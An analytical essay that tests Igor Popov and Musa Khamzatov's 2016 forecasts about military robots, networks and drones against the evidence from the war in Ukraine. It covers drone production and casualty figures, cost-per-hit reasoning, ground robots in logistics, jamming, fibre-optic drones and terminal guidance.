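# Igor Popov's 2016 forecasts of robotized war and the evidence from Ukraine

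## What Popov and Khamzatov predicted in 2016

Two retired Russian colonels, Igor Popov and Musa Khamzatov, published *War of the Future* (*Voina budushchego*), a book about military strategy, in Moscow in 2016. It is 832 pages long and took them three years, according to *Russian Military Theorists Consider Future War*, published in Eurasia Daily Monitor that autumn. Popov worked for 28 years in psychological operations and research, with postings to Ethiopia and Afghanistan. Khamzatov began as a fighter pilot and later held staff and command posts, some in the General Staff. Persson's 2017 review for the NATO Defense College, *The War of the Future*, describes twenty chapters on subjects including cyber war, Clausewitz and military robots, and an appendix of almost 170 pages. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine six years after the book came out, so the two colonels' expectations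 can now be compared with the fighting there.

Russian strategists fall roughly into traditionalists, who stress the qualities of the soldier, and technologists, who stress modern weapons. Persson finds both views in the book. Popov and Khamzatov complain that military organisations are conservative and that the establishment will not listen to outsiders, but they stay close to the official line on colour revolutions and Western-made "controlled chaos". Wawrzeniuk and Göransson (2021), in *Visions of Future Warfare in Russian Military Publications*, read the book alongside three Russian journals and say that it is important in Russian military discussions, but they do not claim that such writing shapes policy. The Eurasia Daily Monitor went further and said that the military leadership was already putting such ideas into practice. The cautious reading seems safer, because these are the opinions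 of two well-connected retired officers and nobody has shown that the Russian army based its plans on them.

### What Popov meant by a robot

Popov defined "robot" narrowly, and his doubts about combat robots are hard to follow without knowing this. Uncrewed machines are usually classified by how much control a person has. A human operator steers a remote-controlled system throughout its task. Most of the small FPV drones in the present war are of this kind, flown by a pilot who watches live video from the drone's camera. A semi-autonomous system does some steps itself, such as navigating or following a target, while a person decides on the rest. An autonomous system carries out the whole task alone, and an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

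Popov set out his own definition in February 2016 at a round table on combat robots. The Epokha analytical centre, where he was scientific director, held it at the newspaper *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye* (Independent Military Review). Military Review's *Fighting robots in future wars* provides the contributions in English translation. The Eurasia Daily Monitor lists military robotics among the round tables in the book's appendix, so the book may well reprint this one.

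Popov complained that people used "robot" for radio-controlled toys, car gearboxes, factory arms and smart bombs alike. He wanted to keep the word for "a system with artificial intelligence possessing a high or total level of autonomy" from a human. That wording comes from *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study of Russian military writing that dates the newspaper's version to 4 March 2016. Thomas credits the definition only to a group of authors, but Military Review prints it under Popov's name. By that standard, Popov said, one could count the world's robots individually, and the other machines called robots were at best automated or remote-controlled devices. He worried that loose language would give decision-makers false ideas of what they were buying. Colonel General Alexander Postnikov, a former deputy chief of the General Staff who spoke after him, saw a particular danger where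 the customer and the manufacturer each had a different machine in mind.

The defence ministry's dictionary defined combat robots much more broadly than Popov did. It described a combat robot as a multifunctional device with humanlike behaviour that performs human functions, wholly or in part, in combat missions, and it recognised remote-controlled, adaptive and intelligent generations. A tracked vehicle with a machine gun, operated by a soldier over a radio link, is therefore a first-generation combat robot by the ministry's definition but not a robot by Popov's.

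The number of piloted drones the two armies fly in Ukraine is therefore relevant to what Popov said about remote-controlled machines, which he viewed much more favorably, but it neither confirms nor refutes what he said about *robots*.

Speaker after speaker at the round table returned to terminology, and one of them, the engineer Evgeny Demidyuk, wanted to replace "robot" with "cyber" for military machines. Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, found the Russian debate less preoccupied with definitions than the Western one, which may be true of the planners they considered but not of this round table. Khamzatov agreed with his co-author Popov that smart missiles are not robots, but he used the word more freely, speaking of robots that could already recognise faces and work in a team.

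### Support machines first, combat robots hardly at all

Wawrzeniuk and Göransson summarise the book's forecasts about machines, which appear on pages 602 to 608. Popov and Khamzatov expected artificial intelligence to bring autonomous and semi-autonomous platforms into service within the coming decades. They expected most of the work to be behind the fighting, in logistics, maintenance and other jobs involved in preparing, supplying and carrying out military action. They also foresaw land and air systems for reconnaissance and intelligence gathering, and missiles with artificial intelligence on board. Since "decades" from 2016 means at least until 2036, the forecast can come true early, but nothing that has happened in Ukraine could prove it wrong.

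Popov and Khamzatov doubted that combat robots would be worth having, given their probable price, the objectives they could achieve and the likely results of using them. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson report no figure for the price, so it is unclear how cheap a robot would have to become before the objection no longer applied.

At the round table, Popov said the public pictures a combat robot as an android running at enemy positions. He thought Russian engineers could build one, but he asked how long that would take, what it would cost, and what an army would pay for hundreds or thousands of them. As a general rule, he said, a weapon must not cost more than its target. He argued that a commander with a brigade of androids would hardly send them into a frontal attack on fortified positions, so line units did not need them for now. He found it difficult to imagine an android doing better in battle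 than a professional soldier, except on radioactive ground. The book likewise says that human soldiers would stay superior for the foreseeable future, except in contaminated areas.

Popov's argument is fairly strong against androids but has gaps when applied to combat robots in general. He compares a very expensive machine with a trained soldier and overlooks the cheap machine that an army can afford to lose. His rule compares the price of the weapon with the price of the target, but doesn't account for weapons that miss or for the person whom the machine replaces. Postnikov started from the need to replace people, saying that armies need robots either to take a human's place in danger or to carry out on their own the combat tasks that people used to carry out. An officer who values his soldiers' lives highly could accept Popov's rule and still buy a machine that costs more than what it destroys.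 If anything, the rule favors using a cheap drone to hit an expensive vehicle.

The claim about soldiers' superiority has no date, "the foreseeable future" being as long as one likes. Its content is clearer than its horizon, though. It would be in trouble if armies began to hand over ordinary fighting on uncontaminated ground to machines because the machines did it better. (An army that does so because it is short of men, or wants to spare them, is a less obvious counterexample.)

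Popov and Khamzatov also wrote that, in the short term, automated systems would be able to solve tasks only in a concrete tactical context. Presumably this means that a machine might scout a street or carry a load along a known route but could not take over running a battle. In the longer term, they wrote, the coordination of humans and robots would possibly improve. Because this second forecast includes "possibly" and has no date, it cannot be proved wrong and deserves no credit if it comes true. The claim about tactical tasks is only a little easier to disprove, since almost any useful machine solves some concrete task, but it does rule out an automated system that plans and directs operations across a whole front.

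Popov told the round table that tactical commanders immediately needed remote-controlled or automated machines for reconnaissance, observation and tracking, in the air and on the ground, along with engineering vehicles. He doubted whether anyone should call them robots. He was describing the needs of 2016, but his judgement implies a forecast that armies would benefit most from simple uncrewed machines that helped soldiers see, and would benefit from them sooner than from autonomous ones.

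He said that civilian business leads robotics because a robotic arm for a car factory is much easier to make than even a primitive remote-controlled army transporter, which has to work where somebody is trying to destroy it. He expected civilian, special and dual-use demand to stay ahead of purely military demand in the near future. He also insisted that everything in a military robot, "from a bolt to a chip", must come from domestic factories, and gave this as a reason experts doubted loud announcements that Russian robots had no equal in the world.

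These two points are in tension. If civilian industry leads and the leading civilian firms are abroad, the quickest way to get a large number of military machines is to buy foreign parts, which the second point rules out. Popov's answer was that in Russia the defence industry should lead, because it has the resources and skills. It is not clear that he thought this would be fast. The second point is also a requirement rather than a forecast, so the war can show whether Russia met it and whether failing to meet it did any harm, but not whether Popov was right.

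### Networks, swarms and helicopters

Robots take up a small part of the book. Popov and Khamzatov cared more about how forces would connect, and they used the term "system-network war" for war in which forces fight together through one information network. The Eurasia Daily Monitor treats the idea as a slight variation on the American concept of network-centric warfare. The term is older than the book, since Persson notes that General Makhmut Gareev, the best-known of the traditionalists, was already criticizing it in 2005.

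Wawrzeniuk and Göransson, who give no page numbers here, report that Popov and Khamzatov expected networked weapons to shorten the cycle of command and control, the time between noticing something and acting on it. Individual weapons would also gain firepower and manoeuvrability. Reconnaissance, command, navigation, logistics and maintenance would join with the fighting units in "systems of systems", and cyberspace would connect the weapons.

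Popov and Khamzatov expected knowledge-centric war to come next. They distinguish between passing on information and passing on knowledge. Individual soldiers would share a picture of the operational situation that only commanders used to have. Command could then be more decentralised, because people lower down would know enough to decide for themselves. They give no date for this either, but it is still one of the better forecasts in the book to test, because it names a cause and an effect that can be checked separately. An army might give its soldiers the shared picture and still make every decision at the top.

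The Eurasia Daily Monitor pointed out in 2016 that Popov and Khamzatov never directly considered a clash between two networked opponents and at most implied it. In hindsight, this looks like a large omission. Allik and colleagues report that other Russian theorists had worried about such a clash. They regarded the American version of network-centric war as a tool for use against technologically weaker enemies and wanted one that would work against a stronger enemy. An opponent with its own network can be expected to attack yours, by jamming among other means, so a forecast that networks will speed up command is incomplete if it leaves out these attacks.

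On pages 584 to 586 Popov and Khamzatov discuss "swarming", a term from the American researchers John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt. The swarm in the book consists of military units rather than drones. The units are spread over a very large area, change their form as the situation requires, and come together quickly and scatter again, under strategic coordination in real time. It was Demidyuk who raised swarms of small drones, at the round table. Dispersed infantry would count as evidence for the book's idea only if the scattered groups also managed to concentrate, because troops who spread out to avoid being killed but cannot mass for an attack would fit only half of the description.

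The most specific proposal in the book (pages 592 to 594) is about helicopters. Popov and Khamzatov recommended, rather than predicted, that armies drop land-based weapons of limited use in street fighting and replace infantry fighting vehicles in cities with a standard "robotized infantry helicopter". It was to hold two crew members, two gunners and six infantry soldiers, so it would not be a robot by Popov's own definition. Light transport platforms and a range of automated air and ground systems were to accompany it. The proposal assumes that helicopters can survive low over a city that the enemy holds, which is doubtful if the defender has enough missiles or drones.

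Popov and Khamzatov made this proposal while discussing "new-type wars" against irregular and highly mobile opponents, for which they thought the overwhelming firepower of traditional forces might be ineffective. They wanted units built around a company of combat troops from the airborne forces, special forces or marines, with cyber and psychological-operations troops attached and historians and anthropologists available (pages 589 to 593). Such fighting would aim less to take ground than to control the adversary and paralyse him, psychologically as well as physically.

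Popov and Khamzatov did not rule out a big conventional war, and they wrote that Russia must keep the forces for one (pages 588 to 589). They thought an attack on Russia "from ocean to ocean" was unlikely because its nuclear and conventional forces would deter it (page 110). That forecast did not cover a Russian invasion of a neighbour. They came closer to what followed at the end of their analysis of the 2003 Iraq war, where they suggested that the world might be entering an epoch of "long and slow moving military conflicts" (page 536, quoted by Persson). They were thinking of states that break apart while outside powers profit, so the resemblance to a war of attrition between two armies is partly luck.

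### Khamzatov's aeroplanes

While Popov focused on costs at the round table, Khamzatov compared robots in 2016 to aviation a century earlier. Before the First World War, most scientists and engineers knew nothing about aircraft, enthusiasts advanced the field by trial and error, and hardly anybody imagined that factories would be making tens of thousands of aeroplanes within a couple of years of war. Production grew because the war created demand for aircraft and governments began to give them priority. Khamzatov saw a similar pattern beginning with robots, as ordinary heavy weapons became more intelligent and computing power became cheaper.

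Khamzatov gave no year or number, but his analogy describes a mechanism: long tinkering, then a war, then very fast growth. That makes it more useful than most predictions of the time that gave dates. It would fail if a large war came and the number of machines stayed small. There was also a recent precedent. According to an unsigned part of the same proceedings, the United States went into Iraq in 2003 with a few dozen drones and no ground robots, and by 2009 it had 5,300 drones and more than 12,000 robotic ground devices, the latter largely in response to roadside bombs. The weak point is again the word "robot", because the machines that multiplied in Iraq were not robots in Popov's sense. Khamzatov's comparison works best if remote-controlled machines count.

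He also expected the army to end up with modern equipment that was already obsolete because, he said, new models were appearing so quickly that a system was out of date before series production began.

He thought ground robots lagged behind flying ones for physical reasons. The air has much the same properties in every direction, and bringing down a drone took trained crews with missiles or specially modified small arms. A vehicle on the ground has to climb, cross rivers and ditches, watch for mines and avoid fire. Its driver has to deal with many unknowns that change from second to second. Software could not yet do this, so most ground combat robots were remote-controlled vehicles, useful in very few conditions. They might achieve nothing against an enemy who fought back, and the cost of preparing, transporting and maintaining them could exceed the benefit. Popov held a similar view on this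 point.

American spending was consistent with this explanation. Boris Putilin, a veteran of Russian military intelligence, told the same meeting that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's money for robotic systems went to aircraft and about 1 per cent to ground machines. The ground would stay difficult, but the air would stay safe only as long as armies had few ways to stop a small drone. Khamzatov spoke of enemy opposition in general terms and did not mention jamming, but Putilin asked who could guarantee that the enemy would not take over a robot's controls.

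Khamzatov added that combat robots needed algorithms that treated them as parts of a combined-arms force, as well as common standards for exchanging data. Without those standards, machines from different manufacturers could not work together.

The only forecast from the round table with even an approximate date came from Postnikov. Citing "some forecasts", he said that truly autonomous robots might spread widely through the ground forces of various armies in the 2020s and 2030s, once humanoid machines were sophisticated and cheap enough for mass use. In the short term he expected mainly semi-autonomous machines in support tasks. Thomas repeats the date for humanoid robots but cites the round table without naming the speaker, so a reader could easily attribute the forecast to Popov, the best-known participant. Popov had argued at the meeting that line units had no use for androids.

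Igor Popov's surname also causes confusion. Colonel Sergei Popov headed the defence ministry's robotics research centre in 2016 and spoke that February, at a separate conference, about how robots would reduce casualties. Pavel Popov was a deputy defence minister. Thomas also cites a 2017 article by an "S. Popov" for the expectation that robots would make up 30 per cent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. That forecast can be tested because it gives a figure and a date, but it is not Igor Popov's.

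## Cheap drones and ground robots used in large numbers

Small drones did not dominate the war at first. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, Russian forces in the early years attacked with columns of armoured vehicles, artillery barrages and compact groups of assault infantry, and soldiers sheltered in trenches much as they had in the world wars. By 2025 both armies had facilities for mass-producing drones, and the front was full of them. This is roughly the sequence one would expect from Khamzatov's comparison with early aviation, but nearly all the figures for the growth in drone use come from Russia or Ukraine.

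### How the numbers grew

Russia entered the war with uncrewed aircraft from established defence firms. Chatham House's list of them, taken from a 2021 study, includes reconnaissance types such as the Eleron-3 (range 30 km) and the Orlan-10 (120 km), some larger armed aircraft, and two loitering munitions, the Kub and the Lancet, which circle and then dive onto a target. The list contains nothing like a shop-bought quadcopter or an FPV drone.

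CSR North-West's *Роботизация поля боя* (2026), a set of slides on battlefield robotization from a Russian think tank, calls the following years a workshop phase. In 2022 people improvised because the regular military structures were not ready. In 2023 the effort grew and drones became widespread among the troops, and in 2024 it brought a steady advantage. By 2025, according to the slides, countermeasures were increasing and light drones were becoming less effective.

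The most quoted production figure comes from two Russians, Yuri Baluyevsky, who was chief of the General Staff from 2004 to 2008, and Ruslan Pukhov, who runs a defence think tank in Moscow. In *The Digital War Is the New Reality* (2026), they write that each side buys hundreds of thousands of FPV drones a month, which equals or perhaps exceeds the production of artillery shells. Putilin told the 2016 round table that the whole American military had 11,064 uncrewed aircraft in mid-2013, most of them small. Each army in Ukraine now buys many times that number every month, although the comparison somewhat overstates the increase because most FPV drones fly only once.

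Baluyevsky and Pukhov also write that drones caused more than 70 per cent of military casualties, citing Russian statistics from the beginning of 2025. They do not say whose casualties these were. The Ukrainian defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). Monthly counts ranged from about 26,000 in February to 34,000 in March and April, with no clear trend. The ministry says that DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system, holds video of every strike.

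Ukraine's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, accounts for part of this total. Its commander reported 13,468 Russian soldiers struck in September, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). The September figure was about 41 per cent of the ministry's figure for all drone units.

The share of all Russian losses caused by drones is harder to determine. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* gives the Ukrainian General Staff's estimate of Russian killed and wounded from every cause in November 2026. It adds that this beat October's record, so October's total was below 68,104. If drones kept up their pace in the last six days of October, they caused about 34,500 casualties that month, or at least slightly more than half of the total. This minimum is consistent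 with the Russian figure of 70 per cent. But the ratio is rough, because the ministry asks for a video of each strike while the General Staff estimates, and Ukraine has an interest in both numbers being high.

Drones still depend a good deal on the weather. On 13 November 2026, Russian troops attacked under fog toward Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, and the drone forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

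Long-range one-way attack drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on arrival, are partly a separate case. Russia has used them against Ukrainian cities since the autumn of 2022, and Ukraine uses its own against targets deep in Russia. In *Battlefield Robotization*, an article in a Russian journal on weapons and economics, Burenok (2025) writes that uncrewed systems began to take on operational and strategic tasks only recently, mainly through long-range reconnaissance and strike drones, and that as strike weapons these drones still come second to missiles. Most of what uncrewed systems do remains tactical, which is close to the limit the book had set for the short term.

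Khamzatov's analogy fits the evidence well, provided remote-controlled machines count as robots. Within about three years of the start of a large war, the machines went from a scarce aid to the main means of killing. Popov's own list of what tactical commanders needed in 2016 matches the first phase, when troops used quadcopters to watch the enemy and correct artillery fire, but it didn't include a cheap armed drone.

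### What a hit costs

Popov's rule was that a weapon must not cost more than its target. If drones often miss, the cost to compare with the target's is the price of one drone multiplied by the number used per hit.

The figures above allow a crude estimate of the second number. If "hundreds of thousands" means 300,000 FPV drones a month for Ukraine, and Ukrainian drones cause about 30,000 Russian casualties a month, Ukraine buys ten drones for every casualty. At an assumed round price of 500 dollars per drone, that is 5,000 dollars per casualty, or 15,000 dollars if Ukraine buys 900,000 drones a month. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because many of the FPV drones attack vehicles and guns instead of people, while heavier drones that drop bombs cause some of the casualties.

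The exact numbers hardly matter when the target is a vehicle. At the same assumed price per drone, an army could use 2,000 drones against an armoured vehicle worth a million dollars before breaking Popov's rule. Baluyevsky and Pukhov make a similar point about tanks, arguing that one with modern protection approaches a fighter jet in price but remains easy to find and hit.

So the rule that Popov used against androids is a very good argument for cheap drones. According to slides from CSR North-West, commanders reject a crewed action even at moderate risk, but will accept one that uses expendable machines without a crew even if it will probably fail.

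The rule is much harder to meet when shooting drones down. According to Military Review, the engineer Demidyuk demanded at the round table that the means of countering a drone cost no more than the drone, and he worried that nobody had worked out good ways to stop small ones. Burenok confirms that air defence often costs more than the target it destroys, especially when the target is a drone. He cites a news report that one laser shot costs 13 cents, while a missile costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Interceptor drones, small fast drones that chase and destroy other drones, also bring the cost of defence closer to the cost of attack.

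Expensive aircraft have suffered too, which counts against the book's proposal to replace infantry fighting vehicles in cities with helicopters. Burenok writes that crewed aircraft have practically stopped appearing over the battlefield. Attack helicopters lob their rockets from a distance, which he thinks mainly affects the enemy's nerves. Baluyevsky and Pukhov want to build the army's armoured forces around well-protected infantry fighting vehicles, nearly the opposite of the book's advice. Helicopters might still work against a militia without drones or missiles, but they seem unlikely to survive over a city in eastern Ukraine.

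### Shop parts and home workshops

Popov was right that civilian technology leads. Baluyevsky and Pukhov write that commercial companies, mainly in huge markets such as China and America, develop and produce the drones most common in combat, including FPV drones and the Chinese Mavic quadcopters. According to CSR North-West's slides, technology used to flow from the defence industry to the civilian sector and now flows the other way. CSR North-West adds that neither army keeps an advantage for long, because both can buy the same civilian technology, and that a technical solution lasts for weeks or months. Khamzatov's complaint that new models go out of date before series production begins looks more convincing now than it did in 2016.

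Demidyuk came closest to describing how the drones would be made. He told the round table that any student with a little technical knowledge could order motors, propellers, a frame, a radio module and a video camera from online shops and assemble a drone without registering it. He meant this as a warning about public safety, and nobody at the round table suggested that an army might want to make drones this way. But it is also a fair description of the volunteer workshops that supplied soldiers on both sides in the first years of the war.

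Khamzatov's analogy is also weakest here, because he expected the war to bring in the factories. When the war in Ukraine began, Chinese firms were already mass-producing small drones for photographers and hobbyists. A good part of the fast growth had therefore happened before the war, in a civilian industry that the armies then drew on.

Popov's demand for wholly domestic parts proved impractical. Baluyevsky and Pukhov say that self-sufficiency and import substitution make it hard for Russia to mass-produce new models, especially when the models change so fast. If Russia had insisted on Popov's standard, it would presumably have had far fewer drones in 2023 and 2024. His worry was reasonable, since a country that depends on foreign parts can lose access to them, and Baluyevsky and Pukhov also worry that Russia will fall behind in computing power. But the war so far suggests that a shortage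 of drones does more immediate harm than reliance on foreign chips.

### Ground robots before the war

Russia's initial plan for ground robots was more ambitious. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016) reports that in February 2016 Pavel Popov of the defence ministry announced a programme for combat robots able to act independently, in special units under one control system.

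The vehicles that followed were mostly gun platforms. Thomas quotes Russian ground-forces analysts who said in 2019 that on-board firepower was the most important thing to improve. The best known of these vehicles was the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle armed with an automatic cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles for destroying buildings and moving targets. Russia tried it in Syria, where its operators repeatedly lost the radio link and the vehicle could not fire reliably on the move. Khamzatov had expected little more of such vehicles in 2016.

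The Pentagon's public plans were different. Putilin told the round table that the open version of its 25-year plan for uncrewed systems contained no armed ground vehicles. It concentrated on transport, engineering and reconnaissance, which is close to what Igor Popov thought commanders needed and much closer to what the war in Ukraine required.

In 2017, during the same optimistic period, S. Popov expected an army with 30 per cent robots by 2025. Others used the same figure. A Russian expert quoted by Allik and colleagues reported that the American army expected robots to form 30 per cent of its combat vehicles by 2030.

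Whether Russia reached the 30 per cent target depends on what one counts. S. Popov's article used a broad definition, reproduced by Thomas, that includes machines with an operator at a control panel. A disposable FPV drone might qualify under that definition, and if each drone in stock counts as a piece of equipment, the Russian army easily passed 30 per cent, but S. Popov can't have meant that. Russia clearly missed the target for vehicles. In March 2026 CSR North-West estimated that remote-controlled tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and heavy artillery, which existed as prototypes, were still five to ten years away from wide use. Under Igor Popov's strict definition, the share of robots in 2025 was close to zero.

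### What ground robots do now

Bendett's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024) reports that ground robots had already taken on combat, assault, supply and medical evacuation by mid-2024. Their use has since grown mainly in supply. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reproduces the DELTA figures for Ukrainian supply and evacuation missions: 7,511 in January 2026, 11,028 in April, 16,664 in June and 25,143 in August. The monthly number of missions more than tripled in seven months, while monthly casualties from drones stayed roughly level.

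The threat from drones created demand for more drones and ground robots. Burenok writes that ordinary supply vehicles must now stay 20 to 40 km behind the line of contact, so aerial drones and ground robots increasingly carry supplies the rest of the way. Soldiers often have to carry the wounded out by hand, which is slow and exposes them to drones. Crewed mine-laying and mine-clearing vehicles have become almost unusable near the front, and robots now do more of that work.

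The DELTA series leaves out combat missions, so it cannot show by itself that support dominates. Farr (2026), in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, reports that about 19 out of 20 tasks are supply or evacuation in the Ukrainian units that use the most robots. Farr writes for a small website and relies on ministry data and a study by Lesia Bidochko, a policy researcher in Kyiv, so the ratio is not a count for the whole army. Still, it would have to be very wrong for support not to dominate.

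Russia also uses ground robots in large numbers, though the evidence comes from Ukraine and is inconsistent. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) claimed more than 500 hits in August alone. By late November, Ukraine claimed over 4,000 hits for the year, but the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was only 3,213. Vivdych (2026) reports both numbers in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. They may differ because one includes damaged vehicles and the other only destroyed ones. Either way, Russia must have had thousands of ground robots, and Ukraine says that losing them forces Russia to send troops and armour on supply runs again.

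The forecast that support roles would come first was right for ground robots. It was less accurate for drones, because armed drones became more important than reconnaissance drones within a few years.

### Whether the soldier is still superior

In April 2026 Ukrainian ground robots captured a Russian position, which could count as evidence against the claim that human soldiers would stay superior for the foreseeable future. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues against drawing broad conclusions from it. Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks and cannot climb, jump or wade as infantry can. A person still steers most of them, through a radio link that the enemy can jam or a cable that can break. Their autonomy is usually limited to a narrow task, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen.

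Khamzatov gave largely the same reasons in 2016, which suggests that the difficulty is lasting and not just a weakness of the machines of that time. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, likewise expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry, but he includes fighting among the things they increasingly do. He is quoted in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*. A Ukrainian company that builds both robots and armoured vehicles says that the robots complement the vehicles and do not replace them, though it has a commercial interest in saying so (Mukhina, 2026, *Robots won’t replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*).

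Popov's doubts about androids have held up better than his other forecasts. Igor Kalyayev, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told the state news agency TASS that humanoid robots were losing out to drones built for specific tasks, partly because they use too much energy and cross terrain badly (*Humanoid robots lose out in competition for combat effectiveness with drones*).

But whether the soldier is "superior" depends on the task. A soldier is still better at crossing broken ground, clearing a trench and staying in it. A pilot with a cheap drone is now better than a rifleman at finding and killing people in the open, and probably better than artillery too, judging by the Ukrainian figures. The section of the book that praises the soldier compares him with a robot that works alone, so a piloted drone doesn't strictly refute it. Piloted drones do make the comparison less useful,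 because armies had to choose whether to give a soldier a rifle or a drone controller.

A rival forecast from 2016 was more accurate on this point. Andrei Grigoriev, who directed Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, a state agency for experimental military technology, predicted "a war of operators and vehicles" in which soldiers would no longer shoot each other. CNAS (2020) takes the quotation from a talk by Samuel Bendett. Grigoriev was too optimistic about the shooting. Infantry still hold the ground, and the operators have become targets themselves. Baluyevsky and Pukhov, citing the Ukrainian site DeepState, describe small Russian groups that slip behind the line to find drone crews. Postnikov had warned the round table that an enemy could stop a "mechanical" army by striking the people who keep it running.

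## Electronic warfare and the autonomy that reached the front

The pilot of an FPV drone sends steering commands and receives live video by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise reaching the receiver is stronger than the wanted signal, the pilot loses control or the picture. The link is most vulnerable at the end of the flight, because the drone is far from its pilot and close to the people it is attacking, who may have a jammer next to them.

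Long-range drones also depend on satellite navigation, since they often have no pilot watching the ground. The signals are very faint by the time they arrive from orbit, so a modest transmitter can drown them out, leaving the drone unable to calculate its position. It can also imitate them, so that the drone calculates the wrong position and keeps flying. *New Technologies in a Special Military Operation* (Burenok, 2025) describes substituting false GPS signals as one of the electronic warfare methods now used against long-range drones.

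### What jamming did to drones

In *A technological war of attrition and how to win it*, written in autumn 2024, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief Valerii Zaluzhnyi writes that the rapid development of electronic warfare in 2023 blocked the effective use of most guided munitions. Guided weapons such as the Javelin missile and the HIMARS rocket launcher had served Ukraine well the year before. He gives this change as one of two technological causes of the deadlock at the front, along with the mass of small drones that made movement across the battlefield impossible.

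Drones also depend on radio, yet they came to dominate the battlefield despite effective jamming, probably because they are cheap. An army that loses most of its 500-dollar drones can still afford to send more, but it would soon run out of guided rockets at the same rate of loss.

Zaluzhnyi's "most" is a commander's judgement, and he gives no count of drones lost to jamming. The rough estimate of ten FPV drones bought for every casualty is also little help, because the other nine include drones that missed, broke down, attacked vehicles or had not yet been used, as well as those that were jammed. The jammed share could be modest or very large. Neither army has much reason to publish it, since the enemy could use the figure to judge how well his jammers work.

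Even without a figure, jamming contradicts Khamzatov's claim that only trained crews with missiles or modified small arms could destroy a drone. He was explaining why uncrewed machines had advanced faster in the air than on the ground, and for that purpose a drone that comes down because its pilot has lost contact is equivalent to one shot down, even though the jammer itself does not destroy it.

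Interceptor drones contradict even the literal wording of Khamzatov's remark. Burenok describes the Tytan, a small German interceptor that Ukraine tested in December 2024 and that destroys its target by ramming it. A person steered it by radio, and the maker was still working on software that would find and follow a target on its own. Jamming can therefore disrupt an interceptor of this kind. Khamzatov's remark may have been accurate for large drones flying over opponents who had no good way to interfere with them, but it did not hold in a war between two armies with plenty of transmitters.

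### New frequencies and fibre-optic cable

The simplest answer to a jammer is to switch to a frequency it does not cover. The enemy then jams a wider range of frequencies and the drone makers switch again, so neither side can expect to gain much for long.

Both armies have also used more relay drones, which pass signals between a pilot and a distant drone. Burenok cites the Dovbush, a Ukrainian drone that can carry six FPV drones under its wings. With a relay on board, it should increase their range by half or even double it. Relays mainly help with range, although a stronger signal is also harder to jam.

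In 2024 Russia fielded drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. The cable carries the commands and the video, so there is no radio link between pilot and drone to jam. The drone has to carry the cable, though, and it can snag or break. Ukraine soon copied the idea. In *How Ukraine Became the World’s Most Recorded War*, a late 2025 interview with Jacobsen, Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, said that both sides were using such drones on a large scale and that by then they were striking far into the rear.

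Fibre-optic drones complicate the usual account that jamming leads to autonomy, because they resist jamming while remaining under a pilot's control until they explode. They are no more autonomous than drones flown by radio. Control by cable was also an old idea. Putilin told the 2016 round table that platforms steered "by wire or radio" are not robots, and noted that the Soviet Union had tested remote-controlled tanks before the Second World War. Someone who foresaw the jamming in 2016 might reasonably have predicted a return to cables instead of a move to artificial intelligence.

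### Software for the last few hundred metres

Terminal guidance is meant to let a drone reach its target even if it loses the link to its pilot. The pilot flies the drone to the area and picks a target on the screen. Software on the drone then follows that target in the camera image and steers toward it, so the drone no longer depends on a link that a jammer near the target could cut. The software also takes over the most difficult part of the flying.

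The American company Auterion has demonstrated the division of work between operator and drone on a farm in Maryland, using five small quadcopters and a Cold War British tank. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells a Bloomberg reporter's account. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's video, selected five patches of pixels on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. Each tracked its own patch and would have followed it if the tank had moved. The drones carried chalk instead of explosives, and nobody was jamming or shooting at them, so the demonstration shows how the method works but not how often it would succeed at the front.

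Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that drones in Ukraine were still flown by hand in June 2026, with neural networks recognising objects and steering the final stretch. In August an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment said that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could finish their task after Russian jamming had cut the link (24 Kanal, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). His unit uses drones, so he is better informed than most commentators, but hardly neutral.

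Whether terminal guidance is worth buying depends on how much it improves the hit rate. If a drone costs *c* and hits with probability *p*, the army pays *c/p* per hit on average. If guidance adds *g* to the price and raises the probability to *q*, the cost per hit becomes (*c + g*)/*q*, which is lower than before when *q/p* is greater than 1 + *g/c*. With a 500-dollar drone and an assumed 100 dollars for guidance, the hit rate has to rise by more than a fifth. Where jammers stop half of all drones just short of the target, guidance that got most of them through would nearly double the hits. Where there is no jamming, guidance might raise the hit rate very little.

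Cheap guidance can therefore pass Popov's cost test, as cheap drones do. It is a small addition to drones that armies were already buying in bulk, and it replaces a few seconds of a pilot's work.

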